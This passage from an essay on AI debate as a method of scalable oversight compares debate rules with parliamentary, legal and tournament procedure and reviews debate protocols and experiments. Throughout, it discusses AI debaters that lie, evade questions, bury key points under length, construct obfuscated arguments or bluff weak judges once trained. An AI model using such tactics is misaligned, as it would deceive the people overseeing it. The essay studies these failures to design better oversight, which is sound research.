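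The evidence from these trials is informal. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they expected some problems to remain. One is the obfuscated argument. When Barnes played both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from pipes, she was fairly sure one argument was wrong but could not find the flaw. Questions don't help much when a debater doesn't know what to ask about. Training could also become unstable, because each debater would have to be predictable to its own copies but not to its opponent, which is a copy of the same system.

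### Whether judges should ask the questions

Judges could also ask questions themselves. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges and AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judges could not see, and argued for three rounds. Some judges only read the finished debate, while others could comment, ask for clarification or question either debater after each round.

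Judges who could ask questions and judges who could not were equally accurate. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Debate itself did help, since the judges were right about 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the possible answers.

Their analysis of the mistakes suggests a reason. When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because of poorly chosen quotations. A judge who has not read the story does not know which passages to ask for. The debaters were based on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, and better debaters might make better use of a judge's questions.

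Questions may do harm when no opponent is there to correct the answers. In Sudhir and colleagues' experiment, a lone adviser had much less incentive to be honest when the judge could question it.

In Irving and Askell's informal trials, a judge who could ask questions avoided the misunderstanding that had decided an earlier debate. Perhaps questions help most when the judge has misunderstood the task and least when the judge lacks the facts. Researchers could easily test this by giving some judges a misleading description of the question.

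### Why a debater needs a chance to explain

If the debaters ask the questions, each has a reason to make the other look dishonest. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but warned that a lawyer could also use it to make the truth look false. In common law trials, the witness's own side can therefore ask further questions afterwards (re-examination or redirect examination).

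*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out what happens without that second stage. A plaintiff and a defendant search for evidence about a disputed fact. There may be only one piece of evidence, which is fairly reliable, or there may also be a second, which is conclusive. Neither side can lie, but either can hide what it finds. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, and may show the court a favourable first piece while hiding an unfavourable second one. If the defendant has not found the second piece, cross-examination is the only way to suggest that it exists.

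In the model, the plaintiff either passes or fails the cross-examination. Tougher questions expose more plaintiffs who are hiding something, but also make more honest ones fail. The defendant's lawyer wants as many failures as possible, so makes the questions tougher until the court would barely take a failure seriously. Re-examination limits this tactic because the plaintiff's lawyer can ask a follow-up question that shows which failures mean very little. The defendant's lawyer therefore does better to choose questions whose results will still count after re-examination.

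Fluet and Lanzi worked through an example in which a court that could see all the evidence would be right 85% of the time:

| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Plaintiffs hiding evidence who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examination | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and re-examination | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

Cross-examination alone catches most of the plaintiffs who hide evidence but still makes decisions worse. In this example, of every 100 plaintiffs who have found the evidence, about 25 honestly present a single favourable piece and about five hide a second. Cross-examination discredits 11 of the honest plaintiffs and about four of the others. The first piece of evidence is right 70% of the time, so about 7.7 of the 11 discredited honest plaintiffs deserved to win. The remaining 7.7 or so discredited plaintiffs,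 honest and dishonest, deserved to lose, so the court would do just as well by tossing a coin for each discredited plaintiff.

So far, the errors have only moved from one side to the other. Accuracy then falls because both sides put less effort into finding evidence, the plaintiff because evidence is less likely to win the case and the defendant because it can rely on cross-examination instead. The plaintiff's chance of finding evidence drops from 86% to 79%, and the defendant's from 50% to 31%.

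With re-examination, the court rejects fewer than one of the hundred plaintiffs who deserved to win, and nearly three who deserved to lose. Both sides also search harder than under cross-examination alone, but less than with no examination. Using both stages can therefore make the court more or less accurate than using neither. When Fluet and Lanzi changed their assumptions about what questions can reveal, accuracy with both stages was 76.0%, slightly worse than with no examination. Under the model's assumptions, cross-examination alone always did worse than no examination.

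Some of this may not carry over to AI debate, because the court in the model reasons perfectly and the parties cannot lie, whereas AI judges make mistakes and AI debaters invent things. In experiments where the debaters already have the whole text, they do not need to search for evidence, so under the model cross-examination alone would not change accuracy. But training could bring back the loss of effort, because a debater whose honest answers often fail under questioning gains less from learning to find the right answer.

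The cross-examination rule in the OpenAI trials could also let an opponent discredit an honest debater. Suppose an honest debater words 5% of answers carelessly. An opponent who asks the same question ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one careless answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and can show the judge only that one. The simplest protection would be to show the judge every answer to a repeated question, or to let the debater explain the quoted answer.

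In training experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a right of reply undid most of the damage from critics who bluffed a weak judge. Although this was a general reply rather than a re-examination, it protected honest work in a similar way.

### Rules for questions in an AI debate

Members of parliament can refuse an intervention partly because their speaking time is short. This reason hardly applies if AI debaters answer questions outside the main debate. A debater could still have good reason not to answer directly, because some questions rest on a false assumption. "Does the ice sink because it melts or because it gets heavier?" has no correct answer if the ice does not sink. Designers could require a response to every question but let the debater reject the assumption and say why.

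If designers allow refusals, the judge should see them. Suppose debaters defending a wrong answer refuse 40% of questions and debaters defending a right answer refuse 10%. A judge who was undecided should then think it 80% likely that a debater who refuses a question is wrong. If the judge never sees the refusal, the judge can't draw this inference, and a dishonest debater can refuse without penalty. Barnes and colleagues intended honest debaters to rephrase a question that the opponent had refused, then quote any further evasion to the judge.

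Refusals would probably become less informative as training went on. A debater that loses votes by refusing will learn to give a vague or slightly irrelevant answer instead, which is the kind of evasion that Rogers and Norton's listeners missed. Showing refusals therefore works best if the protocol also displays the question. Developers could also use a relevance score like Alvarez and Morrier's to flag doubtful answers for the judge. They should not use the score as a reward, because the debater would learn to repeat the words of the question.

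The opponent seems the best choice to ask most of the questions because it knows the material, and Khan and colleagues' results suggest that a judge without that knowledge gains little by asking. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, questioning by the judge works as well as cross-examination followed by re-examination, but only if the judge can ask equally revealing questions. In AI debate, the judge often won't be able to. It still makes sense to let judges ask what a term or a question means.

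A third possibility comes from a dispute over hearings about sexual assault at American colleges. Fluet and Lanzi describe a proposal under which the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones. In an AI debate, a separate model could screen the opponent's questions in the same way, giving it some of a chair's powers. This model could not have a stake in the result, and developers would have to check that it did not block the most important questions.

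Designers also have to decide how many questions to allow. A single question leaves no room to follow up an evasive answer. Committees of the US Congress can make room for follow-ups by setting aside extended time to question a witness. Unlimited questions, however, would let a losing debater overwhelm the judge with trivial exchanges. A few questions, each with one follow-up, would be a reasonable starting point.

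Researchers could test these rules by running debates on the same questions with refusals shown or hidden, and with or without a chance to explain. They should report separately how often the judge rejects honest and dishonest debaters. In Fluet and Lanzi's example, cross-examination exposed 85% of the plaintiffs who were hiding evidence, and a designer who looked only at that figure would have adopted a rule that made decisions worse.

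## Limits on time and length

Besides capping the number of questions, debate rules can limit time or words, as the House of Commons and many AI debate experiments do. These limits save the listener's attention and, where speakers share the floor, stop one person from using up everyone else's time.

Limits also affect which arguments win. A false claim may take one sentence to make and a page to refute, so a tight limit can favour a dishonest debater. A loose limit lets a debater hide the important point, or win over a judge who mistakes length for quality.

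### Five minutes per member

The five-minute rule lets every member of a US House committee question each witness for five minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The chair usually calls a member of the majority party first, then alternates between the parties in order of seniority. Some committees have an "early bird" rule that puts members who arrive late behind those who came on time.

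The rule gives each member five minutes, so a newcomer gets as long as a member with decades of service. In a committee of 40, one round takes three hours and 20 minutes, yet no member has long to pursue a question. The five minutes include the answers, so a witness can use up a member's time with a long reply.

The political scientist Norman Ornstein (2020) told a House committee that the five-minute format works reasonably well for some hearings but is outdated for taking expert testimony or doing serious oversight, because questioning is interrupted so often. The Levin Center, which studies legislative oversight, similarly argues in *Five Proposals to Amend House Rules* (2022) that members struggle to get answers in five minutes and seem rude to witnesses when they try. It adds that abrupt changes of topic confuse the public and leave a hearing record of little use.

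A committee can already relax the five-minute limit by adopting a rule or motion. It may let chosen members question a witness for up to an hour, provided the two parties get equal time, and it may also give its staff up to an hour in total. The Levin Center proposed making longer questioning easier by letting the chair and the senior minority member simply agree to it in an oversight hearing, and by letting any member give their five minutes to a colleague. Six members who pooled their time would give one of them half an hour, but the other five could not question the witness.

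In 2019, the House Judiciary Committee told the attorney general to expect 60 minutes of questions from its lawyers in addition to questions from members. According to Co-Equal (2019), a group that supports congressional oversight, the Justice Department called the committee's conditions "unprecedented and unnecessary", although House committees had long used extended questioning. The objection may be a sign that witnesses find an hour with one questioner harder than a series of short turns. But the department may only have disliked having staff question a cabinet member.

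### Hearings around a table

In June 2021, the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress tried a different format when it took evidence from two experts on civility. In the transcript, *Building a More Civil and Collaborative Culture in Congress* (2022), the chair, Derek Kilmer, complains that the five-minute rule cuts interesting exchanges short and that hearings too often produce "sound bites for social media".

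The committee allowed an hour of questions for each of the two witnesses and combined the hours so that members could move back and forth between them. Members signalled when they wanted to speak, and the chair and vice chair, who came from different parties, shared out the time. Any member who still wanted an individual five minutes could claim it afterwards. The members also sat where they could see each other instead of in rows divided by party.

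Later hearings, such as *Article One* (2022), allowed up to 30 minutes per witness. By its last hearing, in September 2022, the committee had returned to the old seating only once, because of technical difficulties. Its successor kept the roundtable, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Modernization in the 118th Congress*.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the longer format gets better answers, so the case for it rests on testimony from people who wanted reform. At the last hearing (*Congressional Modernization*, 2022), the political scientist Casey Burgat suggested that researchers could test it by analysing transcripts to see whether members ask different kinds of questions and use their time differently when a committee drops the five-minute rule.

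Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the committee changed the seating and the time limit together, had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and mostly discussed subjects on which the parties could agree. There are also few hearings with unusual formats to study. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of questions and answers from 16,130 committee hearings, is useful for comparing members and parties because the rules keep the format much the same, but for that reason it is little help in studying what a different time limit would do.

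Researchers could run this comparison on AI debate quite cheaply by giving debaters the same questions and the same total number of words, divided into either ten turns of 50 words or two turns of 250. The complaint that hearings are disjointed may not apply, since it arises partly from dozens of members with different interests taking turns. An AI debater can continue its own line of questioning in the next turn, however short the turns are. Long replies would still be a problem if questions and answers shared one word limit, so each should have its own.

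### What a very long speech can tell voters

In the US Senate, by contrast, current rules require 60 of the 100 votes to end debate on most bills, so a minority can block a bill by continuing to talk, a tactic known as the filibuster. Some senators speak for hours even when they are certain to lose, as Ted Cruz did in 2013.

Patty (2016), in *Signaling through Obstruction*, uses a mathematical model to explain why legislators who want to be re-elected obstruct bills that will pass anyway. Obstruction takes up the legislator's own time and achieves nothing directly, so voters can infer that a legislator who does it cares about the issue. Gibbs (2024), in *Senators use obstructions like the filibuster to signal policy priorities*, applies a similar idea to parties, which accept the burden of obstruction to show their supporters what matters to them.

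An invented example shows why length matters. Suppose any senator gains 12 points by convincing voters of their commitment. For each hour of speaking, a committed senator loses one point and an indifferent one loses three. An indifferent senator would lose more than they gained by speaking for more than four hours, so a senator who speaks for five hours must be committed. If the Senate limited speeches to three hours, an indifferent senator could give the longest speech allowed and still come out ahead, so voters could no longer tell the two apart.

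Some historical evidence suggests that obstruction conveys information. In *The Filibuster as a War of Attrition*, Dion, Boehmke and colleagues (2016) modelled the filibuster as a contest in which each side learns how long the other is willing to fight. They found the pattern of filibuster lengths that the model predicts. This evidence is indirect, because they used the length of the contest to infer what each side learned. In Patty's model, letting voters see what each legislator does can leave everyone worse off, presumably because it encourages more obstruction.

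Even if these models are right, a long speech shows how much a senator cares, not whether the senator is correct. In AI debate, length does not show even how much a debater cares, because both debaters gain the same amount by winning and can add a paragraph with almost no effort. Length may still impress judges, as it did the judge in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' training experiments. A penalty for each word would make length informative only if it were harder on a liar than on an honest debater, and there is no obvious reason it would be.

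Obstruction also works by using up time that others need. Fong (2023), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Filibuster Reforms*, illustrates this with a proposed reform under which a minority of up to 49 senators could delay a bill by as much as 23 working days but could no longer block it. Suppose the majority has 46 days and wants to pass four bills:

| Bill | Value to the majority | Cost to the minority |
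|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 |
| B | 7 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

If the minority delays every bill for as long as possible, the majority has time to pass only A and B, so it gains 17 and the minority loses 22. The minority can do better by offering to let C and D through in 11 days each. The majority then passes A, C and D in 45 days and gains 18, while the minority loses only 20. Bill B fails although a majority supports it, because there is no time left.

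An AI debater with a weak case could use a shared word limit in the same way, by raising so many minor points that its opponent has no room for the important one. Separate limits for each side would prevent this but would not fully protect the judge, who still has to read everything, so the total length of the debate also needs a limit.

### When the refutation is too long

Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, each have 100 words per turn. They disagree about whether an assumption in a research paper is justified, and the judge will accept the assumption if most of the existing literature supports it. Alice uses 12 words to claim, "Most of the 99 published papers on this question support the assumption." Only 40 of the papers support the assumption.

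Bob has read all 99 papers and knows that Alice is wrong. To prove it, he has to show that at least 50 of them do not support the assumption. At ten words per paper, this takes 500 words, five times his limit. If he describes only ten papers, Alice can reply that at least 50 of the other 89 support the assumption, and a judge who has not read them cannot tell who is right.

Raising the limit to 500 words would solve this case, but Alice could respond by making five such claims. A better rule is to make Alice divide her claim into parts and commit to each one. She has to list the papers that she says support the assumption, and she loses if Bob picks one that turns out not to. Bob's reply might be as short as "Paper 37 tested a different assumption." Alice's list can be long, but the judge only has to check one item on it. The debate about counting primes used the same method.

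The method fails against an obfuscated argument because Bob does not know which item to pick. Suppose a 300-digit number N is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. Bob can run a standard test that shows she is wrong but does not reveal N's prime factors. The judge only knows how to do division, so Bob has to produce a divisor.

Alice supports her claim by dividing the possible divisors, from 2 up to the square root of N, into ten ranges and saying of each that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these statements is false. Finding the false one would mean factoring N, which for well-chosen numbers of this size is far harder than testing whether N is prime, so Bob has to guess. If he guesses wrong, Alice's statement about that range is true and she wins. If he guesses right, she divides the range into ten again.

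Getting down to a single number takes about 150 rounds, so Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about one in 10¹⁵⁰. More words would not help him, because he has nothing to add. The judge cannot tell from the transcript what is happening either, since the debate would look much the same if N really were prime.

### How to check a long argument with few human judgments

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which an honest debater does not have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then has to say where an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims.

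Suppose Alice is the prover and lists 66 of the 99 papers as supporting the assumption. Bob suspects that she is wrong overall but doesn't know which papers she has misdescribed. He can give each of the 66 a 74% chance of supporting the assumption, which implies that about 49 do, just short of a majority of the 99. If about a quarter of her list is wrong and Alice can't tell which quarter, she gains nothing by claiming that all of his estimates are too low.

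This works less well if Alice lists only 50 papers. A single mistake would now cost her the majority, so Bob's estimates would be about 98%. The difference between 98% and certainty is very hard to settle by debate. Prover-estimator debate therefore assumes stability, meaning that the question can be divided up so that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probability that each part is true.

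A newer protocol makes the same assumption but is simpler. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed it, with Brown-Cohen as one of the authors. It has four steps:

1. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims and says whether each is true. Her answers must support her conclusion, by a rule such as majority vote that everyone has accepted in advance.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it is more sensitive than the protocol allows, Alice loses at once.
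3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to divide that one up.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the one claim that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. To calculate it, Bob gives each smaller claim a weight, tᵢ, which cannot be negative. He chooses the weights so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then

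ρ = the smallest possible value of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

and Bob picks claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors must be numerous enough to overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob's chance of picking one of them is therefore at least 1/ρ, although he has no idea which they are.

If Alice lists 66 papers out of 99, at least 17 of them have to be wrong before she loses her majority. Bob gives each listed paper a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ equal to 66/17, or about 3.9. The same calculation gives very different results for other arguments:

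| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's minimum chance of picking an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the assumption | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| None of ten ranges contains a divisor | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| All 1,000 functions in a program are safe | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

If the protocol allows a ρ of up to 4, Alice can make only the first argument in the table. The argument about divisors, which defeated Bob before, now loses immediately.

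Li and colleagues also calculate how many human judgments the protocol needs. In each round, a false claim leads to another false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ, so a debate of d rounds exposes a dishonest Alice with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, this is one in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would expose her with 95% probability, and each debate needs at most one human judgment. If Alice makes 99 smaller claims in each round, a person who checked everything would have to judge 99³ claims, or about 970,000.

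Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier protocol, can settle this kind of question with a single human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,000 claims themselves.

The researchers proved that no protocol can do much better on the same problem if it treats human judgment as a black box, with access to a person's verdicts but not to how the person reaches them. In a case where every step has a ρ of at least 4 and all the final questions are different, Bob and the judge would together need at least 58 verdicts to be right 95% of the time. To do much better, future protocols would therefore have to avoid one of these conditions.

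The new protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, because honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, honesty wins only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on what Alice does. Li and colleagues expect the stronger guarantee to make training more stable, but they have not trained any debaters with the new protocol.

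### What stability leaves out

Li and colleagues think it natural to exclude sensitive arguments, because a conclusion that depends on every piece of evidence is suspect when fallible people judge that evidence. This is reasonable for a literature review, where a careful author does not rest much on a majority of one.

The limit on ρ is a serious restriction for other questions. A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so a proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100. The last row of the table is more worrying, because supervisors of AI systems will often want to know that a program contains no vulnerabilities. An honest Alice who says that all 1,000 functions are safe would lose under any reasonable limit on ρ, even though she is right. If she says that the program is unsafe, she can name one faulty function, and ρ is only 1. The protocol therefore cannot confirm that the program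 has no flaws unless Alice finds a less fragile way to argue for it.

The mathematics also assumes that the person's verdict on the final claim is always right. If people wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least once in 190 debates (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰). A real version would have to tolerate a few losses or have several people check each rejection. Extra checks would not help if people consistently misjudge a certain kind of claim.

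### One message from a critic

The theory is about arguments too long for a judge to read. For shorter tasks, experiments can show how much debate a judge needs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, is the most informative of these because it compares the same debates with and without rebuttals.

The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2. A stronger model, the proposer, answered each question. The critic, a copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. Unlike debaters in most earlier experiments, neither had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct, in one of four formats:

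1. The judge saw only the answer.
2. The judge also saw the proposer defend it (consultancy).
3. The judge saw the answer and the critic's first message.
4. The judge also saw two rounds of speeches, in which neither side could read the other's current speech before writing its own (full debate).

The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. A perfect judge would score 100. These are the gains in points for five pairs of models:

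| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Full debate compared with consultancy | Critic's first message compared with the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | −1.6 |
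| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The gains were statistically significant for the first three pairs but not for the last two. In the successful pairs, most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Approving wrong answers is the more important error to prevent in training, because it rewards a model for bad reasoning.

Rebuttals after the critic's first message made almost no difference. For the first pair, the judge scored 66.1 with the answer alone, 69.2 with consultancy, 84.6 with the critic's first message and 83.3 with a full debate. In all three successful pairs, the scores with the critic's first message and with a full debate did not differ significantly, and the judge gave the same verdict in both formats 94% to 99% of the time. Extra text from the proposer's side did not replace the critic. In a preliminary test on programming problems,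 adding a second independent consultant made no significant difference with one judge and lowered a weaker judge's score.

Longer debates sometimes led the judge into error. In some cases where the proposer and critic agreed that an answer was correct, the judge accepted it after the critic's first message but rejected it after the full debate. The researchers found that the judge had often invented a counterexample that contained arithmetic mistakes. The original instructions had told it to be sceptical and to work through an example of its own. With simpler instructions, the judge scored as well after the full debate as after the critic's first message. Consultancy also improved, and debate's advantage over it fell from 14 points to 7.3. The researchers consider the smaller figure more reliable for this pair.

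### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues attribute the two failures to both the critic and the judge. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than a judge who had seen only the answer, and the judges became less careful. When the gpt-oss judge reached the right verdict without a critic, it had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases, depending on the format. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised what the critic had said.

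This explanation is based on only five pairs of models, and in each pair the two conditions either both held or both failed, so we can't tell which matters more. Another test supports the first condition. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pair with a model as strong as the critic, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 to 3.3 points, because the judge needed less help.

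A single critique uses fewer resources than a full debate and produces labels that are about as good, so it is the sensible place to start when labeling answers with untrained models. But the researchers warn that rebuttals may still matter in training, which they did not test. They suggest the extra speeches could give a system more varied examples to learn from, even if they do not change the judge's verdicts.

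A stronger reason for caution is that a reply may seem useless before training and become necessary once the critic has learned to exaggerate. The critics in this experiment were not rewarded for winning, and when they were wrong, they mostly approved bad answers instead of inventing faults in good ones. In the experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, critics trained against a weak judge learned to bluff, and accuracy largely recovered when the solver could reply.

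Developers could test whether debates can do without a reply by training two systems that differ only in whether they include one, and regularly checking each system's judge on questions with known answers. If the judge without a reply begins to reject correct answers more often as training continues, leaving out the reply is not worth the words it saves.

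## Who speaks first and who speaks last

Adding a reply to a debate also changes who has the last word. The second speaker in an exchange can respond directly to what the first said, and the last speaker in the debate can make claims that nobody will contradict.

### How legislatures order speakers

Legislatures usually alternate between supporters and opponents of a proposal, and call senior office holders and speakers from large parties first. The House of Commons and US House committees follow versions of this pattern. Under the Bundestag's rules of procedure, its president should consider the size of the party groups when setting the speaking order, and should call someone with a different view after a member of the government has spoken.

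Many legislatures give the member who moved a motion a right of reply at the end of the debate. This lets the member answer earlier objections, but if the reply contains an error, nobody can correct it before the vote.

Legislatures give designers plenty of examples of speaking orders but very little evidence about whether the order changes the result. In the Commons, a minister opens and closes the second reading of every government bill, so there are no debates in the opposite order to compare. Party discipline also settles most votes in advance. The parliamentary studies in earlier sections measured who spoke and how they behaved, but none compared decisions under different speaking orders.

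### Evidence from debating tournaments

Debating tournaments are easier to study because a judge picks the winner and teams change positions from round to round. In British Parliamentary debates, which have four teams, the tournament software Tabbycat assigns each team the positions it has held least often where possible, according to its manual, *Draw Generation (BP)*. This rotation spreads strong and weak teams across the positions, so a lasting gap in win rates between positions would probably not reflect the teams' ability.

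Such a gap could have causes other than order, because each position comes with a different job. *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) lists these jobs. The first speaker defines the motion and builds a case for it. The second must accept that definition and refute the case, and the third refutes the second and repairs the first speaker's case. A team might do badly in the opening position because defining the motion is difficult rather than because it speaks first.

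The same problem affects Lincoln-Douglas debate, an American format with one person on each side. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer built a large dataset of college rounds spanning twelve years to test whether either side had an advantage. The side supporting the motion speaks both first and last. A bias towards that side could come from the speaking order, the topics or how judges treat the burden of proof.

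Public Forum, a format popular in American schools, comes closer to a fair test because a coin toss means either side may speak first. Caspar Arbeeny, a debater from Case Western Reserve University, calls speaking second "the largest advantage that any team can have", though this is an opinion based on experience. The debate coach Schurevich argues in *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)* that the second team should have to respond to as many arguments as it would in other formats. If it now has to respond to fewer, part of its advantage may come from that, and a rule could change this without changing the speaking order.

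### Five reports and two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how a listener should arrange a debate when there is time for only two arguments, and worked out exactly how much the order can matter.

Suppose five engineers have each reported on whether a bridge is safe. Alice wants a judge to declare it safe, and Bob wants the judge to declare it unsafe. Each report is equally likely to support Alice or Bob, and the right verdict is the one most reports support. Alice and Bob have read all five reports, and the judge has read none. Alice and Bob can each show the judge only reports that support their own side, and neither can forge one.

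The five reports have 32 equally likely combinations. Before the debate, the judge adopts a rule that turns the arguments into a verdict. Glazer and Rubinstein counted a mistake whenever the wrong side won, and looked for the rule with the fewest mistakes under each speaking order.

When only Alice speaks, she has to show two reports that support her. If the judge accepts any two, she wins wrongly in the ten cases where exactly two reports support her. The judge can do better by putting reports 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, and requiring two from the same group. Alice then never loses when she is right, because if at least three reports support her, two of them must be in the same group. She wins wrongly only when exactly two reports support her and both are in the same group, which happens in four cases.

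**Both speak at once.** Each shows one report without knowing which the other will choose. One of the best rules arranges the reports in a circle and lets Bob win if his report is next to Alice's. If Alice has three reports in a row, she shows the middle one, and Bob has no report next to it. But in ten of the 32 cases, neither has a report that is sure to win, so each has to guess which report the other will show. The wrong side wins half the time in these ten cases, for an average of five mistakes.

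**Alice speaks first and Bob replies.** The best rule accepts only certain replies to each report:

| Alice shows report | Bob wins only if he replies with report | So Alice is sure to win if she has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

If reports 1, 2 and 5 support Alice, she shows report 1. Bob can only answer it with report 2, which supports Alice, so she wins, as she should. If only reports 1 and 3 support her, Bob can answer report 1 with report 2 and report 3 with report 4, so she loses. The rule gives the wrong result in just three cases: Alice wins when she has only 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, and she loses when she has 1, 3 and 5.

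Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule can do better under any of these orders:

| Order | Fewest mistakes | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker | 4 of 32 | 12.5% |
| Both at once | 5 of 32 | 15.6% |
| One after the other | 3 of 32 | 9.4% |

### Why a reply carries extra information

The sequential debate does best because the judge learns from Bob's choice of report as well as from its contents. Suppose Alice shows report 1. Bob knows that report 2 would win him the debate, so he will show it if it supports him. If he shows another report, the judge can infer that report 2 supports Alice. Without that inference, the judge would have only one report for each side, and the chance that Alice is right would be 50% whichever report Bob showed.

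Glazer and Rubinstein calculated what the judge should believe when both debaters play well:

| Bob's reply to report 1 | Chance that Alice is right |
|---|---|
| Report 2 | 20% |
| Report 3 | 75% |
| Report 4 or 5 | 100% |

The reports are equally good evidence on their own, but report 4 is a very weak reply because Bob would have used report 2 or 3 if either had supported him. In a simultaneous debate, we can infer much less from Bob's choice because he did not know what he had to answer.

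The strength of an argument can therefore depend on the order in which arguments are made. Alice wins if she shows report 1 and Bob replies with 3, but she also wins if she shows report 3 and Bob replies with 1. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule has at least one such pair, where neither argument is a good answer to the other.

People seem to reason in a similar way. The economists told students in Tel Aviv that an opponent had shown that education was getting worse in Bangkok. Half of the 38 students chose evidence of improvement in Manila as the best reply, over evidence from Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a later note by Glazer and Rubinstein, students had to answer a friend who praised the musician on the far left of a band. About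 66% preferred to criticise the musician next to him rather than the one standing fourth. A distant reply may suggest that the nearer examples didn't help the speaker's case. These were hypothetical questions about which reply would persuade, so they do not show that real listeners reach better verdicts this way.

In the model, sequential debate has an advantage only if the judge uses the right rule, and the best rule looks arbitrary. Glazer and Rubinstein also tried a rule that people could describe in ordinary words. It requires a speaker to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the region. The judge makes seven mistakes under this rule, more than under the best rule for a single speaker. A judge who has not learned how to interpret replies could do worse with a sequential debate than with a single speaker.

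With a small change to what Alice may say, the right side always wins. She must list three reports that she says support her, and Bob wins if he shows that one of them does not. The same method made a long claim about published papers checkable in the discussion of length limits. Bob speaks last here, but this does no harm because the judge can see whether the report supports him.

### Advisers who cannot prove what they say

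Debaters often make claims that a judge cannot check. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies advisers who make such claims one after the other. As in the earlier model, High wants a policy a little above the best one, θ, and Low wants one a little below it, but here Low hears High's message before replying.

The second adviser can keep the first one honest. Suppose each adviser's bias is 0.1. The decision-maker hears High's claim, then lets Low either accept it or name any policy at least 0.2 below it. If θ is 0.8 and High reports it truthfully, Low wants 0.7. Accepting gives 0.8, and the nearest alternative is 0.6. Both are 0.1 away from what Low wants, so Low has no reason to object.

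Now suppose High exaggerates and claims 0.85. Low can accept that or object by naming 0.65, and it objects because 0.65 is closer to 0.7. High wanted 0.9 but ends up with 0.65, and would have done better by telling the truth. A larger exaggeration also fails, because if High claims 1, Low can name 0.7.

This method stops working when θ is below 0.2, because Low would need to threaten a policy below zero, which the decision-maker would never choose. The decision-maker then learns only that θ is below 0.2 and picks 0.1. Even so, the average loss is about 7 on the scale of the Hong Kong experiment, compared with 308 in theory for High alone.

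Krishna and Morgan proved that no arrangement of two messages always reveals everything. A second adviser helps only if the two lean in opposite directions, and even then not if both have extreme biases or if an extremist speaks last. *A model of expertise* (2001), the published version, adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

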